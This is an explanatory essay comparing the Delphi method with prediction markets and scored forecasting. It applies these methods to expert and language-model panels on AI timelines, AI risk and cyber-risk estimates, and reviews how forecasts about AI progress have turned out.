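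Dalkey's direct comparison was also inconclusive. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of the 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sackman objected that Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random, which is not how a competent committee works.

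Graefe and Armstrong ran a larger test. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Some groups simply met. Others used the nominal group technique, in which members write down estimates, discuss them and give final estimates privately. The Delphi groups had two rounds, and members saw each other's estimates and comments without names. The market groups traded contracts with play money. All the groups answered ten almanac questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given the percentage in 1900.

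| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Meetings | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Only Delphi did significantly better than the average of its own members' first estimates. Compared with meetings, Delphi was more accurate on two questions and never significantly less accurate, while the markets were less accurate on three questions and never significantly more accurate.

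The test suited some methods better than others. Students of equal rank had little reason to defer to each other, so their meetings involved less of the pressure that Delphi is supposed to remove. The markets typically had four to six traders, most of them probably new to the method, and participants rated markets the hardest to use. The results are weak evidence about markets with thousands of traders, but they suggest that an organisation with half a dozen available people would do better to run a Delphi than a market.

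Delphi may also have no special advantage over other ways of getting people to share what they know. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) compared Delphi with a decision by one member, a consensus and a structured debate, using real sales forecasts made by existing work groups. All four methods were more accurate than the average of the members' earlier forecasts, which were biased. Someone who brings a missing fact into the group can correct an error that everybody shares, which averaging cannot do.

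### Markets and scored forecasters

In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if a government falls by June. If the contract trades at 30 cents, people read the price as a 30 per cent probability. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. In Tetlock-style aggregation, named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, forecasters instead state their probabilities. Organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known and use the scores to combine later ones.

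| | Delphi | Prediction market | Tetlock-style aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts chosen by the organiser | People willing to trade | Volunteers, some later selected on their records |
| What they see | Median, spread and selected rationales | The current price | Scores and, in teams, other members' views |
| What rewards accuracy | Usually nothing | Trading profits | Scores and rankings |
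| How answers combine | Median of the last round | Trading sets a price | A weighted and adjusted average |
| Whether the question must resolve | No | Yes, to pay the traders | Yes, to score the forecasters |

Markets and Tetlock-style aggregation give participants an incentive to be accurate, which Delphi lacks. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, by Green, Armstrong and Graefe, lists drawbacks of markets: they need many participants and a clear outcome, and some people find it hard to express what they know as a price. Delphi gives its client reasons as well as a number, but panellists may conform to one another's views.

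Forecasting tournaments normally use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the scale, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

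As *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) explains, the Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent. A Delphi panellist who exaggerates to influence the client faces no such penalty.

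The main evidence on scored forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it as part of a tournament that began in 2011 and posed roughly 100 to 150 questions a year. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that forecasters received $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and that a leaderboard displayed the 20 best Brier scores. The project chose its second-year superforecasters based on their first-year records. *The Good Judgment Project*, an early report by Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, covered more than 2,000 forecasters and found that both teams and markets beat averages of individual forecasts.

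Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to give probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, and poll participants competed on Brier scores.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, which miss recent news, and more weight to people with good records. They also recalibrated the result, because averages of probabilities are often too cautious. For example, if two people start at 50 per cent and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70 per cent, the combined evidence justifies odds of (7/3)², or a probability of about 84 per cent,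 but their average is still 70 per cent.

This was a much stronger test of markets than Graefe and Armstrong's, but it did not include Delphi. Members of the winning teams could learn from each other, as Delphi panellists can, but unlike panellists they were scored. The result also depended on the statistical treatment, so it doesn't show that teamwork alone beats a market. A Delphi organiser who takes an unweighted median of unscored experts' forecasts uses none of the three adjustments.

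Prices can also leave out information that traders have. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked the same people to trade on geopolitical events and to estimate their probabilities. Combining these estimates with the prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, which the researchers took as a sign that prices did not reflect everything the traders believed.

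Larger commercial markets have a mixed record. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared them with poll-based models before the 2024 US election. Over the last month, markets without tight limits on stakes gave Donald Trump an average 57 to 60 per cent chance of winning, against 50 to 51 per cent in the models. Trump won, so those markets scored better, but one election can't show whether 58 per cent was a better forecast than 50. In 24 district contests over six days, the models of the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192, where lower is better. The exchange Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have.

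Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with the exchange Polymarket on central-bank decisions. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had the better average score, 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Many of the daily forecasts also concern the same meeting, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,756.

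### Questions that take decades to resolve

All of these advantages depend on finding out who was right. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked 1 to 549 days ahead, or about a year and a half at most. Atanasov and colleagues found that polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long questions, but even the long questions in that tournament covered far less than thirty years.

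Interest rates discourage trading in prediction-market contracts that take thirty years to pay out. At 4 per cent interest, a dollar due in thirty years is worth 31 cents today. Someone certain that the event will happen would therefore pay at most 31 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does, and someone certain that it won't would pay at most 31 cents for the opposite contract. Together they would put up 62 cents, but the exchange needs a dollar to cover the payout, so even two people who completely disagree would not trade. An exchange can solve this by paying interest on the stakes, but traders must still trust it to exist in thirty years, and many would prefer a profit sooner.

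Scored forecasting has a different problem when questions take decades to resolve. A forecaster who won't be scored for thirty years has little immediate incentive to be careful, and the organiser has no long-range record for weighting forecasters or recalibrating their average. The organiser can use scores from short-range questions instead, but only by assuming that someone who is good at forecasting next year's elections is also good at forecasting technology decades ahead. The tournament data can't test that assumption. How often and how far people update their forecasts also helps to predict their accuracy, but researchers learned this from questions that had already resolved, so applying it to long-range forecasts requires the same assumption.

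Some questions never resolve, because nobody wrote down what would count as the event happening or because the event depends on a condition that never occurs. This can happen even over short periods. Dalkey and Brown had to discard eight of their 40 questions, none of which concerned events more than about six months ahead, because the answers were too complicated to obtain or the published statistics contained no meaningful answer.

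A Delphi panel can produce a median forecast even for a question that won't resolve for thirty years. But the experiments that favour Delphi used short-range forecasts or questions with known answers, and the measured gains from feedback were only a few per cent. An organiser with a thirty-year question can add several related questions that will resolve within a year or two, and score the panellists on those. This would identify panellists who are badly wrong about the near future, but it would still be unclear how closely near-term scores relate to accuracy over thirty years.

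## Delphi and similar panels on AI timelines and AI risk

Most of the best-known forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, come from surveys, tournaments and forecasting websites rather than Delphi panels. Some of these sources borrow parts of the Delphi method. Researchers also kept applying the method itself to AI after RAND's automation panel. Oscar Firschein and colleagues used it to question AI researchers in 1973, and in 2025 Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI.

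### Surveys, tournaments and standing panels

Katja Grace and colleagues have run one-shot surveys of thousands of published AI researchers, who each answer once without seeing anyone else's answers. In 2023 the median date for machines that could do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found the difference puzzling because occupations are just bundles of tasks. A RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), adds that the framing of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A Delphi organiser could have sent both medians back to the panel and asked about the 69-year gap.

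The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to Delphi. Participants forecast over several rounds and exchanged reasons before revising, but they also worked in teams and had incentives that Delphi panellists normally lack. The tournament's results therefore can't show what the rounds alone contributed.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month, and occasionally repeats an old one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 means the technology of a century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

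The Institute publishes LEAP's forecasts and an analysis of the rationales, so panellists could have read them between surveys. But the Institute describes no feedback step, so LEAP looks like a repeated survey rather than a Delphi. New AI systems released over the nine months could explain the shift as easily as anything panellists learned from each other.

| Who answered | When | 25 per cent chance of AGI by |
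|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2048 |
| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Early 2030s |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | February 2026 | 2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2039, if it arrives before 2100 |

The dates are not strictly comparable because the tournament and Metaculus used a definition that includes robotics, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of tasks in every non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

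LEAP's question is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if they do. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). A majority of the panel decides whether AGI has arrived, which is close to what Sackman called "opinion validated by opinion", though the panellists have written criteria to apply.

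### A three-round Delphi on AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a full Delphi for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025 about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons.

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Across the whole panel, 214 people (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, compared with four of the 26 on RAND's automation panel. But only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and the researchers acknowledge that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

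Panellists estimated severity only for risks they considered themselves expert in. This addresses Gordon and Helmer's complaint that guesses dilute the answers of people who know a topic well. But it left only 34 people to rate environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency, and meant that people were rating the dangers they had chosen to study.

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the next five years. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the answers, other people's comments without names, and summaries of those comments. A language model had written at least some of the summaries. The next questionnaire came with each panellist's earlier answers filled in, so keeping an answer took no effort.

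Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from the paper what effect the feedback had. Another researcher could calculate the movement from the data they published. They also name most of the panellists, many of them as co-authors, while keeping individual answers anonymous. Naming the panellists partly answers Sackman's complaint about accountability.

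The panel considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the first scenario, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95 per cent interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
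|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different draw of similar panellists, but not how likely the whole panel is to be wrong. They may also be too narrow. The researchers calculated them by resampling the panel's answers, which normally assumes that the answers are independent, and Sackman noted that this independence is lost after the first round.

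Readers also cannot combine the 24 probabilities into an overall risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring it. The risks overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If the other catastrophes on the list happened only when the most likely one did, the overall chance would be 21.5 per cent, the largest single figure.

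The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. It judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and a majority fell exactly on it. The threshold for that majority is given as over 60 per cent in the main text but over 50 per cent in the supplement.

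By this test, experts agreed on 81 per cent of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of the difference. A median of 5, the highest score, normally means that at least half the panel answered 5, so the majority requirement is nearly met, whereas a median of 3 can occur even when few experts answered 3.

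### What counts as a catastrophe

Sackman's objection to vague questions applies to the study's main result. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could both answer 20 per cent while one imagined an engineered pandemic and the other a series of expensive frauds.

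Saeri and colleagues tested the scale before the first round on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. The researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" losses from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. But "severe" losses end at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The scale also doesn't specify whether to add up losses over the five years. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would total $100 billion, which reaches the catastrophic threshold, but each year's loss alone falls into the gap. Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a formula that overestimates some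 patients' kidney function, causing them to miss out on transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover.

The business-as-usual forecasts will also be difficult to score in 2030 if governments or companies have introduced new safeguards against AI risks by then, because those forecasts assume no such safeguards. The forecasts for the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario will be no easier to check, because the researchers deliberately described it only briefly and accept that panellists probably imagined different policies.

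In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that the 10 per cent line is only a reference point, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. But they also compare the 10 per cent with limits in risk-management guidelines, including some for dams, and conclude that many frameworks would consider such a risk intolerable. That comparison makes sense only if the percentages are more than a summary of belief. A headline on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reads as if the panel had measured that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the sentence below it attributes the judgement to experts.

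Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard would count 2 per cent and 20 per cent as consistent. They also cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so the gap doesn't show which group is wrong.

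### Panels as inputs to models of cyber risk

A panel's answers can be more useful when they concern one narrow quantity at a time. A model of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, might estimate

expected ransom = number of criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × share of victims who pay × average payment.

Suppose 10 groups make 20 attempts each, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. The expected total is $1.65 million. If AI doubles both the number of groups and their chance of success, the total rises to $6.6 million. Errors also multiply, so a panel that overestimates each of the five quantities by 20 per cent will overestimate the total by a factor of about 2.5.

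Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe two studies from 2025 that used two-round panels to supply such numbers. Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with a language model's help, if the chance without it was 25 per cent. The researchers defined the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and repeated the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model solves a harder task, an analyst can look up the corresponding probability. But the study's two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on which panel the analyst uses.

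Steve Barrett and colleagues extended the approach to ten quantities in a ransomware model, including the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes. Their experts saw estimates for a world without language models and judged how much models of different abilities would change those estimates.

### Language models as panellists

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They gave one model five roles, such as malware engineer or intelligence analyst. These simulated experts went through the usual Delphi rounds, with another instance of the model as organiser.

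The researchers first tested the idea on questions with known answers. They removed one score from a table of AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel of models to estimate it from the others. On three such tests, the two strongest models' estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for averaging the remaining scores. Most of the advantage came from knowing the AI systems' names. When the researchers hid the names and the description of the test, the correlation between estimates and true scores turned negative on two of the three tests.

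This is good evidence that language models can use background knowledge about AI systems, but it isn't evidence about Delphi, because the panel answered in a single round without feedback.

Lorenz and Fritz compared language models with human panels on the full Delphi procedure. On Murray and colleagues' malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human panels by 5.0 points on average, much less than the panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed by 12.8 points. Agreement was worse on a study of melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about half the human experts' 120 millimetres.

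A model's agreement with experts can't show that it is accurate when nobody knows whether the experts are right. The models and the experts may also have picked up the same mistakes from the same literature. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests offer only partial validation, because nobody can observe the true value of most quantities in a risk model.

The roles also add little diversity. On Barrett and colleagues' questions, roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same role, they differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one panellist than to five, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, which is consistent with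 what Dalkey and Brown found with students.

A language-model panel makes it easy to find and fix a bad question. On the size of ransom payments, most of the roles started from the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing, although the question was only about those who paid. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the rationales, reworded the question and ran it again, which with human panellists would have meant reconvening them. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6 per cent of the human median.

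The evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events is now stronger. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Risk models, however, consist largely of conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, and Alexander considered it unsettled how well AI forecasters handle these.

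### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Sarma and colleagues complain that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration. Some short-range forecasts have now resolved, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. Researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also made predictions that soon proved wrong about how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow.

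Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

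LEAP's forecasts of AI "time horizons" were also too low. The research organisation METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the times are for someone new to the project. LEAP asked what the longest horizon at 80 per cent success would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

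METR's November figures are for 50 per cent success, which gives longer horizons than 80 per cent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the 80 per cent horizon grew at that rate after May, it would have reached about 11 hours by the November report, roughly three times the LEAP medians.

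These measurements are imprecise, however. In January, Cotra forecast that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95 per cent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours measured in November is within Cotra's original range.

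Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI overtaking human abilities within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

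Todd's missed forecasts probably provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would. AI progress sped up after 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, had not been sure the faster trend would last. That single misjudgement could have made forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. It may not reveal much about who will forecast the next decade best.

None of these results tests Delphi directly. The surveys had one round, the tournament added teams and incentives, LEAP has no described feedback step, and the forecasts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi run to 2030. Feedback might not have helped anyway. As a LEAP panellist in 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, and the score had reached 94 per cent by September. A Delphi organiser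 would have shown Todd a lower median, and moving towards it would have made Todd's forecast worse. The panel's forecast would have improved only if Todd's rationale had persuaded the others to raise their estimates.
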